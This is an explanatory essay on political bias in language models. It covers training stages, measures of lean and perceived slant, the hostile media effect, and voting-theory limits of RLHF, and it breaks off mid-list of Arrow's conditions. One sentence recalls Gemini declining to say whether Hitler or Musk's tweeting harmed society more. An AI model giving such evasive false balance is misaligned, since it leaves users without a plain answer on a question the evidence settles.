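# Political and cultural bias in language models, and why no single system seems unbiased to everyone

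## What does it mean to call a language model biased?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. A model is politically biased if its answers tend to favour some political views over others, and culturally biased if they tend to favour the outlook of particular countries or communities.

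Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, define neutrality, the opposite of bias, as impartiality that gives no political viewpoint preference. Few people would dispute that definition, but people disagree about whether a given answer meets it, because bias is always a departure from some standard and their standards differ.

### How a model comes by its answers

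Developers build a chatbot in stages, and their choices at each stage can shift its political answers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer collects a large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned". From billions of sentences, the model learns grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in the text. The developer has to choose which text to include and what to filter out.

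A pretrained model is awkward to use, so developers fine-tune it, training it further on selected examples to change how it behaves. At OpenAI in 2023, human reviewers followed written guidelines to rate possible answers to sample inputs, and the model generalised from those ratings to new inputs. The guidelines ranged from narrow rules, such as a ban on fulfilling requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as an instruction not to take a position on controversial topics. The company told reviewers not to favour any political group and called biases that still emerged "bugs, not features". Reviewers still had to judge which topics were controversial, which is itself a political judgement in borderline cases.

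Much of this tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. If the raters tend to prefer one political tone, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the language model, even for questions that no rater saw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that the raters' bias made him more nervous than any other kind, and that selecting raters was the part his company understood least, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, engineers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI system applies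 them to supply the feedback, according to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*. This shifts much of the choice from the raters to the people who draft the principles.

Once a model is trained, a company or developer can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. This is the quickest way to change a model's political behaviour because it needs no retraining. Fisher and colleagues mention that Anthropic uses such prompts to steer its models away from subjective political questions.

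Even a finished model can answer the same question differently each time, because it generates text by drawing on probabilities. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that was neutral on average could therefore still produce biased answers occasionally. Altman told Fridman that if someone asked a question 10,000 times and ranked the answers, most users would see something from the middle of the ranking, but the worst answer would get the attention on Twitter. A screenshot is thus weak evidence of a model's default response, which is the answer it gives when nobody has told it which stance to take.

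### Measured lean and perceived slant

Researchers have two main ways to determine where a model's answers stand politically. The first is to ask the model questions and score its answers by fixed rules, which gives a measured lean. The Political Compass, for example, is a multiple-choice test that converts answers into a position on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The second is to show the answers to people and ask which side, if any, each answer favours, which gives a perceived slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study of this second type by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 people in the United States rated the answers.

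Measured lean and perceived slant can differ because the first compares a set of answers with a scoring key, while the second depends on the audience and can change even when the text does not. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether an essay borrows one side's vocabulary, which a reader may notice at once. Readers may also find politics in a plain statement of fact, and Hall told Harrison that a bare just-the-facts tone might itself come across as bias. In his own essay, Hall adds that when language models grade text for political bias, their judgments often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

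### The reference points in use

Both measures need a reference point, the standard from which bias is a departure. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, acknowledges that neutrality "admits many interpretations". The auditors had language models rate the articles, and to make the ratings at least comparable, they included in the instructions a definition modelled on Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule. Five reference points recur in the wider debate about language models.

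The easiest standard of neutrality to apply is the centre of a political test. On the Political Compass, a model that scores at the origin counts as unbiased, and distance from the origin counts as bias. But the position of the origin depends on which statements the test's designers chose and how they scored them. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, observe that nobody argues that the zero point of such a test is neutral, and Fisher and colleagues add that the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. A central score may also mean very little, since random answers could produce much the same result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sets out to test the hypothesis that the smallest models often score near the origin because their answers respond only weakly to the content of the statements.

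Other researchers use the average citizen as the standard. They ask a model opinion-poll questions and compare its answers with the public's. This approach has some democratic appeal, but researchers must decide which public to use. Stray and colleagues also raise the same objection as before, that a distribution of opinion only describes what people think, and nobody has shown that it is neutral.

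On factual questions, expert consensus seems the natural reference point. A model that affirms climate change is not biased just because some voters reject the statement. Hall takes this view when the evidence is overwhelming. He recalls that in February 2024, Google's Gemini was asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting had harmed society more, and it left the answer to the individual. But expert consensus can't settle questions of value. Experts can estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but they have no special authority on whether it is worth the cost. The line between factual and value questions is also hard to draw. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes over facts are really about which sources to trust and how to read them.

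The standard of equal treatment compares a model's answers to opposing requests. If a model writes a forceful essay for stricter gun laws, it should write an equally forceful one against them. Companies favour versions of this standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for instance, rests on the principle that a question's political wording should not alter the objectivity of the answer. Fisher and colleagues describe a closely related standard, "uniform neutrality", under which a system gives roughly the same answer to the same question whatever information it has about the user. A model can meet this second standard without being balanced, since it could give every user the same partisan answer.

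The last reference point is maximum equal approval, proposed by Stray and colleagues. By this standard, the neutral answer is the one that opposing sides approve of equally, at the highest level they can reach together. The people who disagree decide what counts as neutral, though Stray and colleagues concede that approval is not the same as truth.

### One question, several verdicts

Hall, Westwood and Grimmer asked the models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or keep it. People can agree on most of the facts about this question and still weigh them differently. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that human life keeps its value even after a terrible act. Harrison reports that the answer left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and that readers saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments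 for both sides, noted that the states remain divided and found no widespread consensus, and readers rated its answer neutral. According to Hall, they rated a third answer, from Amazon's Nova, fairly far to the right.

Google's answer was therefore unbiased by the measure of perceived slant. Whether it was biased relative to the average citizen depends on the poll. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) drew on a July survey of 3,554 adults, of whom 66% were in favour and 32% opposed. An answer that divides its space equally gives half of it to a view held by about a third of the public, and a supporter of capital punishment could fairly call that tilted towards abolition. Four months later, Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reported a Gallup reading of 49% in favour, the first below half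 since 1971. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, gives 45% opposed in the same poll of 1,200 adults, which Gallup took in the aftermath of a failed execution in Tennessee. An equal division closely matches the Gallup figures. Some of the gap between the polls may reflect a real change of mind between July and November, and some may reflect the pollsters' methods, but the published percentages alone cannot separate the two. In 1994, when Gallup recorded 80% support, the same answer would have been far from the average citizen's view.

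Google's answer might also fail by other standards. Harrison notes that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant. A reader who thinks execution is wrong in principle may resent seeing it presented as an open question. Testing whether the model treats opposing requests equally would take two more requests, one for the case for abolishing the death penalty and one for the case for keeping it. If the model wrote the first and refused the second, it would be biased by that standard, even if its default response was balanced.

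The Alibaba answer also counts as biased by some standards and not by others. It took the minority position in both polls, and readers noticed its slant. But it is consistent with expert consensus as long as it misstates no fact, and it meets the test of uniform neutrality if the model recommends abolition to every user. Even the label "left-leaning" fits loosely. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 84% of Republicans and people who lean towards them favour the death penalty, but so do 51% of Democrats and their leaners, with 48% opposed. Stray and colleagues analysed how their participants' positions on 20 issues relate to one another and found that opinion on the death penalty is nearly unrelated to the main liberal–conservative axis. A scoring key that counts opposition to executions as liberal therefore follows a convention about the parties that slightly more than half of Democrats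 don't fit.

### The claim that no single system will satisfy everyone

If judgments of bias depend so heavily on the standard and the audience, perhaps no single system could seem fair to everyone. OpenAI came close to this position in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, when it responded to users who had shared answers they considered politically biased. It accepted that many of the concerns were valid and promised better default behaviour, more public input, and a system that users could adjust within limits. It also argued against building "a single, monolithic AI system", because letting one company decide everyone's limits would concentrate power. OpenAI accepted that disagreements would always exist, but it did not say that an unbiased system was impossible.

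Altman went further the next month, in the interview with Fridman six days after GPT-4's release. Fridman raised a complaint that ChatGPT wrote longer praise of Joe Biden than of Donald Trump. Altman said he was not proud of the bias in the version ChatGPT launched with and that GPT-4 was much better, but that "no two people are ever going to agree" that one model is unbiased on every topic. Later he said there would be "no one version of GPT that the world ever agrees is unbiased", according to The Singju Post. He thought the solution was to give users more control. He also predicted that GPT systems could become far less biased than any human. The two predictions are compatible because a system can become less biased without everyone agreeing that it is unbiased, but calling it less biased makes sense only if someone has chosen a reference point.

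The claim that no single system seems unbiased to everyone has a strict version and a strong version. The strict version is that no system will seem unbiased to every person on every topic. This is hard to deny, since one person who finds a system biased on one topic is enough to make it true of that system. (Altman's wording about "no two people", taken literally, claims more, and any two people who both found a model unbiased would refute it.) But the strict version doesn't specify how many people must be unhappy, or how unhappy, so a developer could accept it and change nothing.

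The strong version holds that whatever a company does, some large group, such as Republicans, Democrats, or the supporters or opponents of some policy, will find its model slanted against them. This does not follow from the strict version. If seven in ten people on each side of the death penalty debate accepted the same answer as fair, the strict version would still be true, because three in ten on each side would not accept it. The strong version would be false for that question, unless three in ten already counts as a large group. The strong version is therefore the one to test, most directly by having people on opposing sides judge the same answers.

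## Why does the same answer look biased to one reader and fair to another?

Psychologists were studying this question in television and newspapers decades before chatbots existed. Their main finding is the hostile media effect, the tendency of committed people on both sides to see the same report as biased against them. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had found a better-known pattern when they gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, which had mixed results on whether executions deter murder. Each side accepted the evidence it liked, criticized the rest and became more convinced of its position. The hostile media effect at first seemed to be an exception to this pattern, because people who find support in mixed evidence might be expected to find it in a mixed news report too. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) argued in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*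 that the same habit of mind produces both results.

### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Over the following weeks, Vallone and colleagues recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%. All 144 students watched the same six segments of American network news, lasting 36 minutes, then filled in a questionnaire about the coverage.

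| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. Each also inferred that the editors personally held the opposite view to its own.

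Part of the disagreement was about what the programmes contained. All the students had just seen the same tape, but the pro-Arab students reported more than twice as large a share of favourable references to Israel as the pro-Israeli students. Both sides also expected the coverage to turn undecided viewers against them. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation, since each side would presumably have preferred the opposite. Vallone and colleagues could not tell whether people notice attacks on their own side more when they hear them or remember them better afterwards.

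The two sides also disagreed about what a fair programme would have contained. Someone who believes the facts mostly favour one side will expect an honest report to favour that side too, so a report that divides the blame evenly looks like a distortion. To separate this from differences in perception, Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for how favourable each viewer thought the content was, and the two sides still disagreed sharply about its fairness. Similarly, two readers may agree that a chatbot's response gives each side half the space, and both may object because neither thinks half is the right share.

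The experiment can't show which side was right about the coverage, because the tape consisted of real broadcasts that weren't written to be balanced, and Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness. The neutral students' average rating of 3.8 was on the anti-Israel side of the scale and closer to the pro-Israeli average, although later summaries often say that non-partisans found the coverage neutral. Only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli students' view of the coverage. Those who rated themselves as better informed fell midway between the two sides.

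Among the committed students, those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to see more bias against their side, with a correlation of 0.31 in the pro-Israeli group and 0.41 in the pro-Arab group. One explanation is that an informed viewer can name more facts that the programme left out. But the students who said they knew most also tended to be the most emotionally involved, and the study could not fully separate the effects of knowledge and involvement.

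### How large the effect is

The effect does not appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% of them said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either man by then, and the researchers then looked for an issue that people cared about more. The number of users who think a chatbot is against them may therefore depend on how many have strong views on the topic they ask about.

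Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, pooled 46 results from the Beirut study and 22 later ones, using an analysis planned in advance. Each experiment showed the same report to two opposing groups. The average gap between the groups' ratings was 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. If the ratings follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each side, there is about a 68% chance that each sees the report as more favourable to the other side than their opponent does. With no gap between the groups, the chance would be 50%. Krismer criticises the methods Hansen and Kim used in 2011, but notes that the gap he found is comparable to the correlation of 0.296 they estimated from 34 studies.

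The Beirut study had the largest effect in the set, at 2.24 standard deviations, while a few experiments found a gap in the friendly direction. Later studies also tended to find smaller effects, though some of that decline may come from the Beirut study, because the next-oldest experiment Krismer included dates from 2001. For an ordinary political topic, 0.67 is a better guide than 2.24 to the effect to expect.

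Krismer also separated neutral reports from slanted ones. Both sides may agree on the direction of a slanted report and still disagree about how far it leans, which researchers count as a relative form of the effect. The average gap was 0.83 for neutral reports and 0.35 for slanted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. When a chatbot answer does lean left, Democrats and Republicans can therefore partly agree that it does but disagree about how far.

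Liberals and conservatives in the United States seem about equally prone to partisan bias, the tendency to rate the same information more highly when it suits one's own politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined experiments on this bias and found an average correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a negligible difference.

### How reasonable readers can come to disagree

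Readers who see hostile bias may be reasoning rationally. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that people who only want the truth can still disagree about a source. In their model, a reader cannot check a report directly and has to judge the source's quality by how plausible its reports are. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the paper has poor information or poor judgement. Accurate sources contradict the truth less often than inaccurate ones, so a source that contradicts what someone firmly believes will look inaccurate to that person.

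The same reasoning applies to suspicions of slant. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether a policy works. Before reading the answer, the first thinks there is an 80% chance that the policy works, and the second thinks there is a 20% chance. Both think there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is slanted and will say "it works" whatever the facts are. If it is not slanted, it will be right 90% of the time. The chatbot answers, "it works".

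The first reader thinks an honest chatbot would have given this answer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For the second reader, the figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A slanted chatbot would have given it for certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives each reader's new suspicion:

- First reader: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.74) ≈ 0.37
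- Second reader: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.26) ≈ 0.62

Both readers began with the same suspicion of the chatbot, read the same words and reasoned correctly, yet only the second now thinks it is probably slanted. By the same formula, the answer still raises the second reader's estimate of the probability that the policy works from 0.20 to 0.39, and the first reader's from 0.80 to 0.91. People can therefore grow more suspicious of a source even as it persuades them.

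The gap matters more for a chatbot that someone consults repeatedly. Suppose the two readers ask about three unrelated policies, start with the same odds on each, and hear "it works" every time. Suspicion reaches about 0.51 for the sympathetic reader and 0.96 for the other. It rises even for the sympathetic reader because an honest source should sometimes say no.

The disagreement about the source disappears if both readers find out what happened. If the policy worked, both put the chance of slant at 0.32, and if it failed, both put it at 0.81, whatever they believed at the start. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news companies bend reports towards what customers already believe because this makes the companies look accurate, and they do so less when customers soon learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of tax policy or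 a foreign war. Many of the questions on which people accuse chatbots of bias are like tax policy, because the outcome may take years to emerge. On a question of value, such as the death penalty, there may be no outcome that could settle the matter.

Survey evidence fits this account. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a poll in which nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. They also point out that the 1979 capital punishment experiment, which psychologists usually read as evidence of biased thinking, is equally consistent with Bayesian reasoning. But the account doesn't explain why the Stanford students disagreed about how many favourable references they had just heard. Beliefs about the Middle East can rationally change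 how much someone trusts a broadcast, but they shouldn't change how many references that person counts in it, so the Beirut result probably needs both explanations.

### Cues about a chatbot's loyalties

In the worked example, both readers started with the same suspicion of the chatbot, but in practice people hear about a chatbot's politics from politicians, news reports and friends before they use it. Suppose someone tells the second reader that the chatbot is biased, which raises their initial suspicion from 0.3 to 0.6. The same answer now raises their suspicion to 0.85, and their estimated probability that the policy works rises from 0.20 to only 0.27, instead of 0.39.

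DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a warning of this kind on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be persuasive without inventing evidence, then tried to change their mind in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, a quarter read a general message that AI systems can be biased, and a quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last quarter also read the message about training data, along with true facts about Sam Altman's donations and public statements, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi,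 whichever belonged to the party they opposed.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which is 28% less, and by 0.93 with the milder partisan warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% under the strongest warning. The general notice that AI can be biased made almost no difference, so the effect depended on whose side the chatbot seemed to be on. Republicans who saw no message were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but the partisan warnings raised this suspicion in both groups and reduced persuasion by statistically similar amounts.

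In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of having stopped paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments to defend their own side. The participants also did not all read the same text, because ChatGPT replied live to whatever they wrote.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,197 Americans read the same article on gun regulation, with carefully balanced arguments for and against. Only the stated author differed, and was either a human journalist, an AI system, or the two working together. Readers saw less hostile bias when they thought an AI had written the article alone. Huh and colleagues had expected this, on the theory that people assume machines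 have no politics. They had also expected the benefit to be greatest among people who liked AI, but it appeared only among those with negative or moderate views of it.

A label can make the same words seem fairer, and a warning can make a chatbot less believable. Neither result shows whether an answer favours one side. If trust in a chatbot falls after a politician calls it partisan, the accusation alone may have caused the fall, with no change in the chatbot's measured lean. In China, the loyalty that matters most to readers may be national. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) has a foreign or a domestic chatbot correct climate misinformation framed as a contest between countries, with or without showing its evidence. Because the experiment varies nationality and evidence separately, it can test whether showing evidence overcomes distrust of a chatbot's nationality.

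People also infer a system's loyalties from what it says. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 participants, who accepted and relied on an AI system more when they thought its output matched their own politics. They took the match as a sign of objectivity, and were more willing to let the system use sensitive functions on their phones or to support its use in approving loans. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) found a similar pattern with a much simpler kind of AI, a program that flagged unusual decisions. Its 804 participants read about cases such as a loan manager's frequent refusal of mortgages to same-sex couples or a judge's frequent rulings against polluting companies. How far they trusted the program and how fair they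 thought it was depended partly on whether its verdict suited their politics, even when the analysis accounted for their general attitudes towards AI.

An answer that nobody complains about may still be slanted. In the experiments reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which it was. They then gave opinions on unfamiliar political topics or divided a budget among four areas of government. The slanted chatbots swayed them whether or not the slant matched their own politics. Readers can therefore miss a real slant as well as see one that isn't there. Neither error shows how often opposing sides would disagree about ordinary answers, which Westwood's and Stray's teams set out to measure in large rating studies.

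## Does it follow that no single system can satisfy everyone?

The hostile media effect makes it plausible, but does not prove, that any single system will leave some large group dissatisfied. Philosophers have argued that neutrality is impossible in principle, and computer scientists have proved that training one model on the preferences of people who disagree always has downsides. Both bodies of work support the strict version of the claim better than the strong one.

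### The philosophical argument

Fisher, Appel and their co-authors base their argument on philosophers who wrote about governments, and hold that the same principles apply to companies that develop AI. They argue that every available answer, including a moderate one, takes some position. Following John Rawls, they say that even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who thinks a certain view deserves no hearing doesn't share those values, and may think a chatbot that gives it a hearing has taken sides.

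They argue that a system can't become neutral by staying silent, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. One of their examples is neutrality in international conflicts, which often benefits the stronger country. Similarly, if a chatbot refuses to write campaign leaflets for anyone, a challenger working alone loses much more than a candidate with paid staff. If it writes leaflets for both, the challenger gains more. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, credits the philosopher Joseph Raz with showing that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, which would make neutrality an illusion.

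Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully check whether a system is neutral. Neutrality could depend on an answer's consequences, which are too uncertain to trace, or on the developer's intentions, which outsiders cannot observe.

The leaflet example also shows the limits of this argument. Refusing both candidates and helping both are each neutral if the reference point is equal treatment of requests, but neither may be neutral if it is the effect on the race. A developer therefore can't be neutral by every standard at once, but may still meet one that it has chosen and announced. Because intentions and consequences are hard to check, bias is as hard to prove as neutrality, but this difficulty doesn't affect measurements of perceived slant.

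Fisher and colleagues concede that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. It requires that the justification for a principle not assume that one idea of the good life is better than others. They also argue that developers can approximate neutrality, quoting Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight techniques for doing so. Iwasa instead reads Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality. This dispute is about whether an answer is neutral, whereas the strong version of the claim is about whether a large group finds it slanted. An answer could fail a philosopher's test of neutrality and still seem fair to most people on both sides.

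### How much disagreement people will accept

In a simple model, whether one answer can satisfy everyone depends on how far apart people's views are and how far from their own view they will accept an answer. Suppose political views lie on a line from 0 to 100, with one group at 20 and another at 80. If everyone accepts answers within 25 points of their own view, the group at 20 accepts nothing above 45 and the group at 80 accepts nothing below 55, so no answer satisfies both. If they accept answers within 35 points, any answer from 45 to 55 satisfies both, even though their views are no closer. In general, two groups share an acceptable answer if their tolerance is at least half the distance between them, which is 30 points here.

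People within a group differ in how distant an answer they will accept. Suppose one group is at 20, the other is at 80, and tolerance within each is spread evenly between 10 and 50 points. An answer at 50 is 30 points from both groups, so half of each accepts it. An answer at 40 satisfies three-quarters of the group at 20 and one-quarter of the group at 80. The total is the same, but satisfaction is no longer equally shared. The answer at 50 succeeds only if satisfying half of each group is enough.

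The hostile media effect means that groups must be more tolerant for one answer to satisfy them all. If the group at 20 perceives an answer at 50 as being at 60, and the group at 80 perceives it as being at 40, both see a gap of 40 points instead of 30. Adding more groups can also make agreement harder. With a tolerance of 35, the group at 20 accepts nothing above 55, and a third group at 95 would accept nothing below 60, so no answer could satisfy both.

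The model also assumes that an answer is a single point on the line, but a balanced response sets out the views at both 20 and 80 without choosing between them. Both groups will accept such a response, however low their tolerance, if they only need an answer to state their own view well, but both will reject it if they object to any answer that includes a view far from their own. Stray and colleagues found some readers who objected to any mention of the other side, but on average balanced responses won similar approval from both sides.

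### What training does when raters disagree

The technical arguments concern RLHF and its single reward model, which usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula links the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the share of raters who prefer A:

share preferring A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B. The formula reproduces this split if A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a high score after subtracting a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The weight of this penalty is the regularisation strength.

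*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses a known exact solution to this problem. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score ÷ regularisation strength). With two answers, this becomes:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(1 ÷ regularisation strength)

If the two answers are equally likely at first and the regularisation strength is 0.05, the exponent is 20. The new odds are about 55 to 1, so the tuned model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. Other settings produce very different results:

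| Share of A before tuning | Regularisation strength | Share of A after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 86% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 36% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that with no penalty, a 51 to 49 split is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time. More accurate scores would not prevent this, because the scores in the example already match the raters' split exactly. The bottom two rows of the table show that the original model's leanings also matter. If it almost never gave answer A, it may still prefer B after tuning, even though most raters chose A.

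Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that encourages varied answers and, in theory, makes the tuned model reproduce the raters' split. In tests on two small models, a practical version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

Reproducing the split treats the minority better, but it doesn't satisfy more people. Suppose users are divided 55% to 45%, like the raters, and each is satisfied only by their own side's answer. A model that gives the majority's answer 98% of the time satisfies about 55% of users on average. A model that reproduces the split satisfies 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. The minority's chance of getting its preferred answer rises from 2% to 45%, while the majority's falls from 98% to 55%. To improve results for both sides, a developer needs an answer that both would accept.

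### One reward model or one language model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model tuned with a single reward model must fall short of what a group wants by at least a certain amount. This minimum grows as the group's share of the raters shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive.

An experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, illustrates the problem. The model was trained to write film-review text using comparisons between pairs of texts. The more positive text won 80% of the comparisons, and the shorter text won the other 20%. The tuned model wrote positive text, but its output did not reflect the preference for brevity. In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted both groups' choices fairly well, with 67% accuracy for one and 70%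 for the other. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, but it applies to a single reward model and doesn't rule out a single language model that serves both groups. Their method trains a separate reward model for each group, then tunes one language model to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tuned model's answers beat the untuned model's in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. For a model tuned with a single reward model on the ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55% and 45%.

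The method resembles the search for maximum equal approval, but these results may not carry over to politics. A film review can be positive and short, but no answer can recommend both keeping and abolishing the death penalty. The method could still favour a balanced response if both sides rated it reasonably well. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also attributes the neglect of minorities to how developers combine preferences, and offers a way to build in goals other than maximising average benefit.

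### RLHF as a voting system

Raters' choices can depend on things that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these things hidden context. It proves that if the pairs of answers are chosen at random, a single RLHF reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others.

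This rule doesn't always favour the majority's partisan answer. Suppose the 55–45 example also included a balanced response, and everyone ranked their own side's answer first, the balanced response second and the other side's answer last. If one person in ten on each side then moved the balanced response to first place, the rule would favour it.

| Answer | Average vote share if everyone puts their own side first | Average vote share if one in ten puts the balanced response first |
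|---|---|---|
| Majority's answer | 55% | 52% |
| Balanced response | 50% | 55% |
| Minority's answer | 45% | 43% |

The balanced response now gets the highest score, although nine in ten people on each side would still rather have a partisan answer. But raters could reverse this result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to do so. Suppose a tenth of all raters, all from the majority, vote for the minority's answer whenever it is paired with the balanced response. The balanced response's score then falls back to 50%, and the majority's answer leads again.

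Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, with raters who mostly come from high-income families. These raters would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Suppose including the information makes an answer one point worse for 80% of raters and ten points better for the other 20%. The answer improves by 1.2 points on average, yet it loses four out of five comparisons with the answer that leaves the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answers have the highest average benefit.

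Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large this loss can be. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. They assume that raters choose partly at random, but more reliably when they care more about the difference between the options.

Suppose one answer is worth 1 point to 9% of people and nothing to everyone else, while each of the many other answers is worth 0.04 points to the remaining 91% and nothing to the 9%. Suppose also that people pick the answer they prefer 99% of the time when a full point is at stake, but only 55% of the time when 0.04 points are at stake. A vote between any two answers then splits almost evenly. One answer has about two and a half times the average benefit of any other, but nobody could tell which one from the votes.

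When each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can avoid this kind of loss in every case, but some limit it better than others. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, has the lowest possible distortion. RLHF can do far worse, partly because it optimizes for a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's votes. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the loss is for an actual chatbot. They also concern average benefit, which can be high even when one side is very unhappy.

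### What the voting theorems rule out

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two older theorems to RLHF. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He set four conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
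- If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- No single person always decides the result.

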